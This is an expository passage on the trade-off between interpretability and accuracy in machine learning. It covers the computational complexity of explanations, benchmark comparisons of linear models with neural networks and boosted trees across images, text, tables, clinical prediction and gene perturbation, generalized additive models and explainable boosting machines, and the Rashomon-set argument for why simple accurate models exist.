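Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what they would have to change, and doesn't need names for the hidden units. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared models by how much computing it takes to answer questions of this kind. They treated one type of model as more interpretable than another if the same question belongs to an easier class of computational problems for the first. They considered only models with yes/no features and a yes/no output.

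Their linear model is the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and a constant and says yes if the total is 0 or more. Suppose a bank approves a loan when

4 × (steady job) + 3 × (no missed payments) + 1 × (existing customer) − 5 ≥ 0

An applicant with all three features has a total of 3, and the bank approves. The researchers' first question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. Losing the job brings the total to −1, so one change is enough. Changing either of the other features alone would not reverse the decision, since missed payments would leave the total at 0, which the bank still approves.

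A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. No single feature is enough, because even a steady job leaves a total of −1 if the other two are absent. A steady job guarantees approval when combined with either no missed payments, which gives a total of at least 2, or being an existing customer, which gives at least 0. There are therefore two smallest sufficient reasons, each with two features.

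The last question is how many of the possible applicants with certain fixed features the bank would accept. Of the four possible applicants with a steady job, it would accept three.

To answer the first two questions about a linear model, a computer only has to rank the features by how strongly each one supports the decision, then flip the top few to look for a reversal or hold them fixed to look for a sufficient reason. The number of steps is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The ranking fails for a network because the support one feature gives can depend on the others, as with the two switches.

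| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of accepted combinations | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

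A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The staircase network helps show why networks reach this level of difficulty. Its second unit, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes "x₁ and x₂", and relu(1 − x) computes "not x", so a network with enough of these units can compute any logical formula. If an input makes the formula false, asking whether any change to the input would reverse the network's answer is the same as asking whether anything makes the formula true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues' proof starts instead from a problem about graphs.

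Sufficient reasons are harder still. The bank can confirm a proposed reversal by running the network once on the changed input, but to confirm a sufficient reason it must show that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the decision. With 50 features left over, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. This check is coNP-complete, a level of difficulty that mirrors NP-completeness. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is in the class Σ₂ᵖ because it means searching among sets that are each hard to check.

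Counting is #P-complete, the counting equivalent of NP-complete, for both perceptrons and networks. But Barceló and colleagues also show that a perceptron's count is quick to approximate, and quick to compute exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Neither is quick for networks, under the usual assumptions. Counting is easier for decision trees than for either, but perceptrons have the advantage over trees on sufficient reasons, so neither of those two is better overall.

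These hardness results all hold for networks with only a few layers, so they give no reason to prefer a shallow network to a deep one. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty and found one case in which depth matters. If the weights have limited precision and a conjecture about that scale is true, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, though the result doesn't show whether it is easier for 6 layers than for 7.

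### Where linear models become hard too

Barceló and colleagues studied single decisions, while Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, looked for features sufficient for every decision a model could make. For linear models, finding the smallest such set is coNP-complete, although the smallest set for a single decision can be found in polynomial time.

A feature's weight fully describes its effect on the score, but not its effect on the decisions. Suppose the bank changes the constant in its loan formula from −5 to −6. It then approves exactly those applicants who have a steady job and no missed payments. Being an existing customer still has a weight of 1, but it never changes a decision. To discover this, the bank must check that no combination of the other features falls just short of the threshold, and with many features there are too many combinations to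 try.

For neural networks and decision trees, by contrast, the global set is easier to find than the local one. Bassan, Amir and Katz attribute this to the number of minimal sets. A model has only one minimal global set, made up of the features that affect at least one decision, so a computer can test the features one by one. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and the computer has to find the smallest among them.

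*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining just two linear models makes it intractable to find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason. The paper studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. A pair of rules gives an idea of why the problem is hard. Suppose one rule accepts an input if its weighted total is at least 100, and the other accepts it if the total is at most 100. An input that satisfies both must total exactly 100, and finding weights that add up to an exact target is an NP-complete problem when the numbers are large. With both weights equal to 1 and a target of 1, the same two rules describe the staircase light. A computer can, however, explain small ensembles of decision trees efficiently.

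The same study lists computing exact Shapley values as #P-complete for a single linear classifier, even with independent features. This is consistent with the simple split of the flat's price into 20 for size and 15 for age, because that split divided a score, while the hard problem is to divide the yes-or-no answer computed from the score.

Barceló and colleagues don't offer their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. It depends on which questions the researcher picks, and it describes the worst case in a class of models, so a bank might still get a quick answer about its own network. Bassan, Amir and colleagues likewise separate computational interpretability from human understanding. The two can differ widely. A computer can find the smallest change for a perceptron with 50,000 features by sorting a list, while people in the flat-price experiments struggled with eight features.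 The same question is NP-complete for the class of networks that includes the staircase network, but anyone can answer it for that network by looking at four rows of a table.

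## How much accuracy and capability does the added complexity buy?

The gain from a deep network over a linear model depends mostly on the kind of data. It is large for photographs and often a few percentage points for tables with columns such as age and income. For some scientific problems, researchers still disagree about whether there is any gain.

### Images

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues compared methods for recognizing handwritten digits, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels misclassified 12% of the test digits. Straightening slanted digits beforehand lowered this to 8.4%. LeNet-5, a network with several layers, misclassified about 1%.

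Linear models struggle with pixels because the brightness of a single pixel has almost no fixed meaning. Suppose the pixels of a black-and-white photo take values from 0 to 1, and its negative replaces each value x with 1 − x. People can recognise a cat in either version. A linear model with constant b₀ and weights w₁ to wₙ gives the two versions scores that always add up to

2b₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

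whatever the photo shows. To give both versions of a cat a score above zero, the model needs this total to be positive. To give both versions of a dog a score below zero, it needs the total to be negative. No choice of weights can do both. With only two pixels, this is the problem of the staircase light, because (0, 1) is the negative of (1, 0) and (0, 0) is the negative of (1, 1).

Engineers used to get round this by designing features by hand. For the 2010 ImageNet contest, which had 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories, they wrote programs that summarised the edges and colours in each part of a photo, then trained classifiers on the summaries. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported results on the same test photos for AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. The best published system with hand-designed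 features chose the wrong category for 45.7% of photos, and AlexNet for 37.5%. When each system could name five categories and needed only one to be right, the error rates were 25.7% and 17.0%.

AlexNet's last layer was a linear classifier, working on 4,096 features that the earlier layers had computed from the pixels. The two systems therefore differed mainly in where their features came from. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned from unlabelled photos, and it got 13.5% of ImageNet's validation photos wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues had already reached 9.0% in *CoCa* (2022) by training the whole network for the task. AlexNet's error rate comes from a different set of ImageNet photos, so it is only roughly comparable with these two figures.

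The hand-designed system made more errors than AlexNet and was not much more transparent. It described each photo with thousands of numbers about edges and colours, and nobody could say what most of them meant. So although its last step was linear, that step was not decomposable in Lipton's sense.

### Text

Linear models do better with text than with images because a word has a more stable meaning than a pixel. "Awful", for example, nearly always counts against a film. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) trained a linear classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. It got 8.8% of 25,000 test reviews wrong. On the same test, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) reported an error of 3.2% for *XLNet*, a transformer, which is a type of network that repeatedly updates its representation of each word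 using the other words in the text. Some of the gap comes from XLNet's earlier training on a huge collection of other texts, since the linear classifier was trained only on reviews.

Predicting the next word is harder, because the meaning of the last few words depends heavily on what came before them. An n-gram model predicts by counting word sequences. A five-gram model, for example, takes the last four words and counts which words followed them in its training text, falling back on shorter sequences when the full one is rare. Anyone can trace a prediction back to these counts, even though the model isn't linear.

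Researchers score language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. *One Billion Word Benchmark* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported a perplexity of 67.6 on news text for a five-gram model, which predicts words from counts of sequences up to five words long. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported 21.8 for a neural network on the same test. Counting fails on sequences that are absent from the training text, and most are absent. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so even a billion words of text contain almost none of them. A neural network can learn features that similar sequences share, and so apply what it learned from one sequence to another.

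Better next-word prediction has led to systems that do different jobs. By autumn 2026, people were using language models to write and debug software, answer questions about photographs and search for mathematical proofs. No linear model has been a candidate for this work, so there are no two error rates to compare, and the gain is in capability. A linear model turns a fixed list of inputs into a number, whereas a working program may run to thousands of symbols, each of which has to fit the ones before it. A five-gram model could produce a program one symbol at a time, but it would choose each symbol using only the previous four, so it could not take account of a variable name that appeared earlier.

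### Tables

In a table of loan applicants, every column already has a meaning, so a network benefits less from learning its own features. The usual alternatives are decision trees, especially boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Many older comparisons used poor data. For *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 tables from earlier studies and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tables derived from images, data generated by a formula and tables with fewer than 500 training rows. They tested 16 models, including linear and logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and one model built to be readable. For most models, they tried 200 settings besides the default.

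Boosted trees remained strong, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them once the researchers had tuned them and averaged the predictions from several settings. Erickson and colleagues included linear models only as a simple baseline. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

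A lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of tables, but the rating doesn't measure how large those wins are. A network with a 10.0% error rate on every table would beat a linear model with a 10.1% error rate just as often as it would beat one with a 30% error rate. A bank deciding whether to give up its formula needs to know which of these gaps is closer to the real one.

*Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared the two methods, both with default settings, on 243 tables with yes-or-no targets. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of the tables and had no advantage on the rest. Averaged over all the tables, its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher, or about three fewer errors per hundred cases. Random forests are neither deep networks nor the strongest tree method, so this figure is only a rough guide to what the best current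 models would gain.

### Networks that have already seen other tables

Three of the models in TabArena were tabular foundation models. A foundation model is a network trained on a broad collection of data so that people can use it for many tasks. TabPFN, the first tabular one, learned a general way of getting from examples to predictions by training on artificial tables. A user gives it the training rows and the new row together, and it returns a prediction in one pass, without adjusting any weights.

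Erickson and colleagues found that these models dominated on small tables, even without tuning. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that the new version handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features. Without tuning, it beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program run with its default settings, on every TabArena classification table with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features, and on 87% of a larger group that included bigger tables. The company reports that TabPFN-2.5 also outperformed tuned trees. These results come from a less compute-intensive version of TabArena with a single test split per table, and a win rate has the same weakness as an Elo rating.

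TabPFN is harder to explain than an ordinary network. Linear regression turns the training rows into a short list of weights, and an ordinary network turns them into a long one. TabPFN does not produce a separate formula for each table. It computes each prediction by processing the new row and the training rows together through 18 to 24 layers. Prior Labs can convert the model for a given table into a smaller ordinary network or collection of trees that keeps most of the accuracy, but the conversion is meant to speed up predictions, and the smaller size does not by itself make either one readable.

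### Clinical prediction

Medical researchers have compared logistic regression with other models more often than researchers in most fields. They usually measure a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC between the two methods was zero on a logit scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, that interval would put machine learning between 0.71 and 0.78. Machine learning was ahead on average only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, where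 its advantage of 0.34 would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that this result concerns only AUC, which depends on how a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients well and still predict double the true risk for every patient. Of the 71 studies reviewed, 56 didn't report whether predicted risks matched actual rates, and only one reported whether using the model would lead to better decisions. The review also didn't examine whether sample size or tuning explained the differences between studies.

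Even so, Hu and colleagues think that logistic regression tends to suit clinical tables, because these are often small and noisy, with a few well-chosen features whose effects are close to linear. They cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many cases of the condition per feature as logistic regression to give stable results. They conclude that better data would improve predictions more than a more complex model would.

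The terms of this debate don't separate readable models from unreadable ones. Hu and colleagues count logistic regression as machine learning if a program has tuned it and selected its features from the data, but the result is still a weighted sum that a doctor could read. The 2019 review came before the tabular foundation models, which do best on small tables, so its finding of no benefit covers only the methods of its time. Clinical researchers would have to repeat the comparison to know whether that finding still holds.

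### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Deep networks seem more promising in biology, because genes affect one another in complicated ways. A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, and the number of copies is called the gene's expression. Biologists can turn a gene up or down, called a perturbation, and measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form some 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have therefore trained foundation models on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run.

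Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. They repeated this five times, splitting the pairs differently each time.

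The main baseline for the seven deep models was an additive model, which sums the effects of turning up each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises the expression of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and turning up gene B lowers it by 0.5, the additive model predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. The deep models all had substantially larger errors, even though the additive model uses no data on pairs and cannot represent an interaction.

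Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in only 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene in these data, or about 4%. No deep model detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline is a crude detector, because it flags an interaction wherever the two single effects add up to something large. The deep models also rarely predicted that two genes would have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

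In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that had not been perturbed in training. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the training perturbations. The researchers then gave the linear model the internal features that two of the deep models had learned, and it did as well as those models or better. The most accurate method was a linear model whose features came from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell.

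Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues say that their baselines cannot represent realistic biology, so this result doesn't mean that cells are linear. They conclude that the deep models have yet to learn that biology. They used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines. They asked the models' original developers to review their code, to guard against running the models badly.

### The dispute about scoring

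In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer compared the average with two deep models, GEARS and scGPT, on three data sets. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual changes in expression. The average beat GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10, but on the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were small and not statistically significant. They found that the average does so well partly because cells with one perturbation looked much like cells with any other, apart from the targeted gene.

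For example, suppose every perturbation stresses the cell, which raises the same 50 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit, and also raises two genes specific to that perturbation. The average response across perturbations predicts the 50 correctly and misses the two. Its correlation with the truth is about 0.98, although it misses everything that distinguishes one perturbation from another.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found such shared changes in real data. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in a resting and growing phase of the cell cycle, against 25% of untreated cells. They therefore measure changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated cell, which would remove the 50 stress genes from the score in the invented example. With this stricter measure, predicting the effects of new perturbations was much harder than it had seemed from earlier scores,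 though some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

Miller and colleagues give the strongest defense of deep learning in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested on 14 data sets whether each of 13 measures could distinguish a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Average squared error and the usual correlation often failed, while measures that ranked predictions or gave more weight to the genes specific to each perturbation reliably succeeded. On the reliable measures, deep models beat the average, the untreated cell and the linear model, and sometimes the additive model. An earlier paper, *Diversity by Design* (2025), showed that training with a weighted error also improves the models, because the ordinary error favors predictions close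 to the average for every perturbation.

According to Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, the corrected measures are better at exposing models that always predict the average, but they depend on which perturbations go into the reference. Including the test perturbations leaks information from the test into the score, while using only the training perturbations means that scores from different splits of the data are no longer comparable.

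Whether a deep model outperforms a simple baseline can depend on the metric. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a deep model and tests how well its predictions can be matched to the right perturbation. On one cell line, the model scored 0.749 on this test, against 0.709 for a baseline that reused the effects measured in other cell lines, but the baseline's predictions correlated better with the actual changes. On a second cell line, all five deep models had an average error at least ten times that of predicting no change.

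The largest comparison from 2026 also had mixed results. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 measures. For pairs of genes, additive and linear baselines often predicted the overall expression profile better than more complex models did, provided at least one of the two genes had appeared alone in training. PerturbNet, a deep model, was clearly the best at identifying which genes had changed. For single genes, the average overlap between its list and the true one was 0.56. No method worked consistently on new types of cell.

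In several of the 2026 results, the successful linear model used features from a deep network. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tested models on a cell line absent from their training data. A linear model reached a correlation of 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep model, though predicting each perturbation's average effect in other cell lines did better than both. The linear model represented each gene with numbers that a language model had produced. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) likewise found that linear regression on a foundation model's internal features scored about as well as the full network. Anyone can list the weights of such a linear model, but the features they apply to have no names. The additive model's inputs, by contrast, are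 the measured effects of two known genes.

### What the gain depends on

Most of these results fit one explanation. A network improves most on a linear model when the inputs are raw, because it can learn features that people would otherwise have to design. It improves little when the input columns already contain the relevant information and their effects roughly add up, as in the experiment with gene pairs. It also needs enough examples to learn the interactions that exist.

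Noise in the outcomes also limits the gain. Suppose patients with identical records often have different outcomes, so that even a perfect model would misclassify 20% of patients. If logistic regression misclassifies 22%, no network can improve on it by more than 2 percentage points, however much data it is trained on. By contrast, people rarely disagree about whether a clear photo shows a cat, so a better model could remove nearly all of a linear model's errors on such photos.

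The size of a data set can overstate or understate how much relevant data a model has learned from. The gene models had trained on millions of cells, but in the test on pairs they had only 162 perturbations from which to learn what perturbations do, which is a small sample. Small samples don't always favour linear models, since TabPFN and its relatives do best on small tables. These models have already learned from a great many other tables, so the number of rows in a new table understates the data they have learned from.

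The explanation is also too coarse to predict the winner on a particular table. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) calculated hundreds of properties for the 51 TabArena tables, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and how strongly the columns were related. After correction for the number of properties tested, none was reliably associated with whether neural networks or trees did better. One property was associated with the advantage of foundation models over other models, but it predicted the winner on a new table no better than always picking the family that won more often.

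Herre and colleagues did find one useful rule for choosing between two recent foundation models. TabICLv2 tends to do better when columns repeat each other's information, and TabPFN-2.6 tends to do better when each column adds something new. They acknowledge that 51 tables may be too few to reveal other patterns. They also didn't study linear models as a separate group, so their results don't show whether a table's size or noise can predict when a linear model is good enough. An analyst can find out for a particular table by fitting both a linear model and a neural network and comparing their test errors.

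## Can a model be flexible and still be readable?

A network may beat a linear model on a particular table simply because a feature's effect doesn't follow a straight line. For example, the price of a flat might fall with age for the first 60 years and then rise, because buyers like period buildings. A linear model has to describe this with one weight, which will be wrong for new flats, old flats or both. Replacing the straight line with a curve would solve the problem, and a person could still see how age affects the predicted price by looking at the curve.

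### One curve per feature

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weighted feature in the linear formula with a function of that feature:

ŷ = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function can have any shape. A linear model is a GAM in which every function is a straight line. For a yes-or-no target, the sum passes through the same S-shaped curve as in logistic regression. The table shows a few points from two invented functions for the estate agent's flats, with values in thousands.

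| Size | Contribution | Age | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m² | −45 | new | +30 |
| 70 m² | 0 | 20 years | +12 |
| 80 m² | +12 | 60 years | −20 |
| 120 m² | +40 | 120 years | +10 |

Analysts usually shift each curve so that its average over the recorded flats is zero, which makes b₀ the average prediction, here 145. The prediction for an 80 m² flat that is 20 years old is then 145 + 12 + 12 = 169. As with a linear model, the global explanation also gives the local one, and the contributions add up to the prediction. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, calls such explanations exact and contrasts them with the approximate ones that analysts compute for opaque models.

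A GAM is less simple than a linear model. In the linear model, ten extra square metres added 20 to the price of every flat, but in this GAM they add 12 to the price of a 70 m² flat and about 7 to that of an 80 m² flat. A GAM with eight features has eight plots instead of eight weights, so in Lipton's terms it is as decomposable as a linear model but harder to simulate.

Analysts can fit the curves in several ways. *GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of additive model, including models built from smooth curve segments, small trees, or a separate neural network for each feature. The model with neural networks remains readable because each network has only one input, so a person can plot its output. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012), the first large comparison of fitting methods, found that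 small boosted trees, averaged over random samples of the data, worked best when there were not too many features.

### How an explainable boosting machine fits the curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which researchers at Microsoft released as free software in 2019, is a tree-based GAM of this kind. It first sorts the values of each feature into narrow bins, such as flats of 70 to 71 m². It then predicts the same price for every flat, the overall average, and calculates the errors.

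Next, it fits a very small decision tree to those errors using size alone. Suppose the tree splits the flats at 75 m², and the larger ones sold for 40 more than predicted, on average, and the smaller ones for 30 less. The program adds a small fraction of this correction to the size curve. If the fraction is 1%, the curve rises by 0.4 above 75 m² and falls by 0.3 below. The program then fits a tree to the remaining errors using age alone, and does the same for each remaining feature in turn. It repeats this round many times and stops when the error on a held-back set of flats stops falling.

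Because each tree uses only one feature, the sum of all the trees that use size depends only on size. The program can store that sum as a list with one number per bin and discard the trees. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced this way, because a single tree may split on size and then on age.

The program repeats the procedure on several random samples of the flats and averages the results. The spread of those results gives an error band around each curve. The band tends to be wide where there are few flats, so a bump there may not reflect a real pattern.

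### Pairs of features, and what remains out of reach

A GAM with one curve per feature still can't represent an interaction. It would add the same amount for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat as in a five-bedroom flat. In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of features:

ŷ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only selected pairs of features, because 450 features form 101,025 pairs, too many for anyone to read. After fitting the single curves, the program runs a quick test on each pair. It divides both features into high and low values and measures how much a separate correction for each of the four combinations would reduce the remaining error. It then fits a full term only for the pairs that would reduce the error most. A reader can view each term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution.

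The staircase light shows what a pair term adds. Each switch has only two positions, and a straight line can fit any two points, so a GAM without pair terms is no better than a linear model and always predicts 0.5. Adding one pair term lets it predict the light exactly. But suppose the light has a third switch on a middle landing, so that flipping any of the three turns it on or off. Knowing the positions of only two switches no longer helps predict the light, so even a model with all three pair terms always predicts 0.5.

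An analyst could add a term for three features, but a reader would need a stack of heat maps to see it, and 450 features form about 15 million triples. Pair terms also make some questions harder to answer, such as how few features would have to change to reverse a decision. In a GAM without pair terms, a computer can answer this by ranking features by how far changing each one could move the score toward the opposite decision. With pair terms, the effect of changing one feature may depend on the others, as in a neural network.

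Correlated features cause trouble even without interactions. When an agent recorded the same floor area twice, a linear model could split the weight between the columns in any proportion. In a GAM, the analyst can add any curve h to the first column's function and subtract it from the second's:

[f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)] = f₁(x) + f₂(x)

If two columns are exact copies, their plots can take almost any shape without changing the predictions. Exact copies are rare in practice, but the number of rooms is correlated with floor area closely enough that their curves are partly interchangeable. An EBM is trained in small steps, one feature at a time, so it tends to split an effect between correlated features. Each curve then looks flatter than it would if the other feature were absent, and a reader may conclude that neither matters much.

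### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, US researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana trained a neural network for the project, which was the most accurate model. Another researcher used the same records to train a system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

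Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they could explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. Hospitals usually admitted these patients and often sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added risk. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

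The network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use the network on patients. Testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records, and a model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have scored better on them.

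In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem by fitting a GAM with pair terms to the records of 14,199 patients, using 46 features. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two heights, and the height for patients with asthma was lower, which means the model predicted less risk for them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients too received faster or more intensive care. The model's AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression, so in this case the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque random forest.

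A doctor can correct such a model by setting the asthma term to zero, or to a positive value based on medical knowledge. This leaves every other term unchanged. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model would be less reliable, because the terms for features that go with asthma, such as other lung conditions, could capture part of its effect. If the column is kept during training, the asthma term captures that effect, and the doctor can then change the term.

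The edited model will probably predict the recorded deaths slightly less well, since asthma patients in the records survived more often. But it is meant to identify who would be safe without intensive care. No one can estimate the right value for the asthma term from the records, because they include few asthma patients who went without such care.

The correction also depends on a reader recognising the mistake. Every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a blood-test curve that treatment had slightly lowered might have looked plausible. In the flat-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were in some cases less likely to correct its mistakes. The pneumonia case shows that experts can find a dangerous pattern in a readable model, but not how often they would.

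### Benchmarks of readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, 68,500 runs in total, and judged how readable the plots were. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

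"No strict trade-off" is a weaker claim than "no loss". A strict trade-off would mean analysts could never gain accuracy without giving up readability, and a few readable models with competitive scores are enough to refute that. An analyst could still lose accuracy on a particular table by choosing a readable model. Kruschel and colleagues released their study in 2024, before the newest tabular foundation models. The more recent TabArena included an EBM, but boosted trees and neural networks ranked highest.

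*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, on 216 real tables. It tested nine methods on 137 regression tasks, which predict a quantity, and seven on 79 classification tasks, which in this study had yes-or-no targets. Four methods appeared in both groups. The researchers kept the models small where they could, for instance by limiting decision trees to six questions in a row.

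In regression, the methods fell into a clear order. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best. Another GAM, built from neural networks, came next, along with linear regression on squares and products of the features. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. Properties of a table, such as how close its target was to a linear function of the features, helped predict which method would do best on it.

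The methods had no such order in classification. EBMs did slightly better, but most methods' scores overlapped heavily, and the same kinds of table properties helped little in choosing among them. This is possibly because a yes-or-no decision requires less precision. If the true risk follows a curve and a bank refuses everyone above 20%, a straight line that crosses 20% at the same point gives the same decisions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Billa and colleagues found similar results with a measure that uses the predicted probabilities.

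They also found that methods that explicitly search for a small model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax." A standard decision-tree program picks the best question at each point and doesn't revisit the choice, but a program that guarantees the best small tree has to rule out all the alternatives. For a bank that trains a model once a year, a formula it can read may be worth a few hours of computing.

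Billa and colleagues compared only methods they counted as interpretable, so their results don't show how much less accurate a readable model is than a random forest or a deep network. Their definition was also broad enough to include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases. That procedure is easy to understand, but it produces no formula to read.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

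Benchmarks can show that readable models often do well, but they don't explain why. Rudin and her co-authors wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that one might find it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real data sets. Rudin's group has proposed an explanation based on how many good models a data set allows.

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set makes this precise:

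R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

For a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the lowest error in F. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

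Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large set probably contains a simple model. In their first version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. If a share r of all models is good, the chance that k random models include at least one good one is roughly

1 − (1 − r)^k

Suppose the class has 100,000 models and 1% are good. The researchers calculate that the best model in a random sample of 526 then has at least a 99% probability of coming close to the best in the class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

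Simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They might all lie in a part of the class that contains no good models. The second version of the argument therefore assumes that every good model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. It also assumes that error changes smoothly, by at most K times that distance. The simple model nearest to the best one then satisfies

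L(simple) ≤ L(f̂) + Kδ

If Kδ is no more than θ, this simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. A larger set can contain more simple models, because it has room for more good models that are far apart, each with a simple neighbour.

This version relies mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to good ones, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest training several ordinary methods on the same data. If they all perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an accurate readable model is more likely to be worth the computing time.

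### How noise enlarges the set

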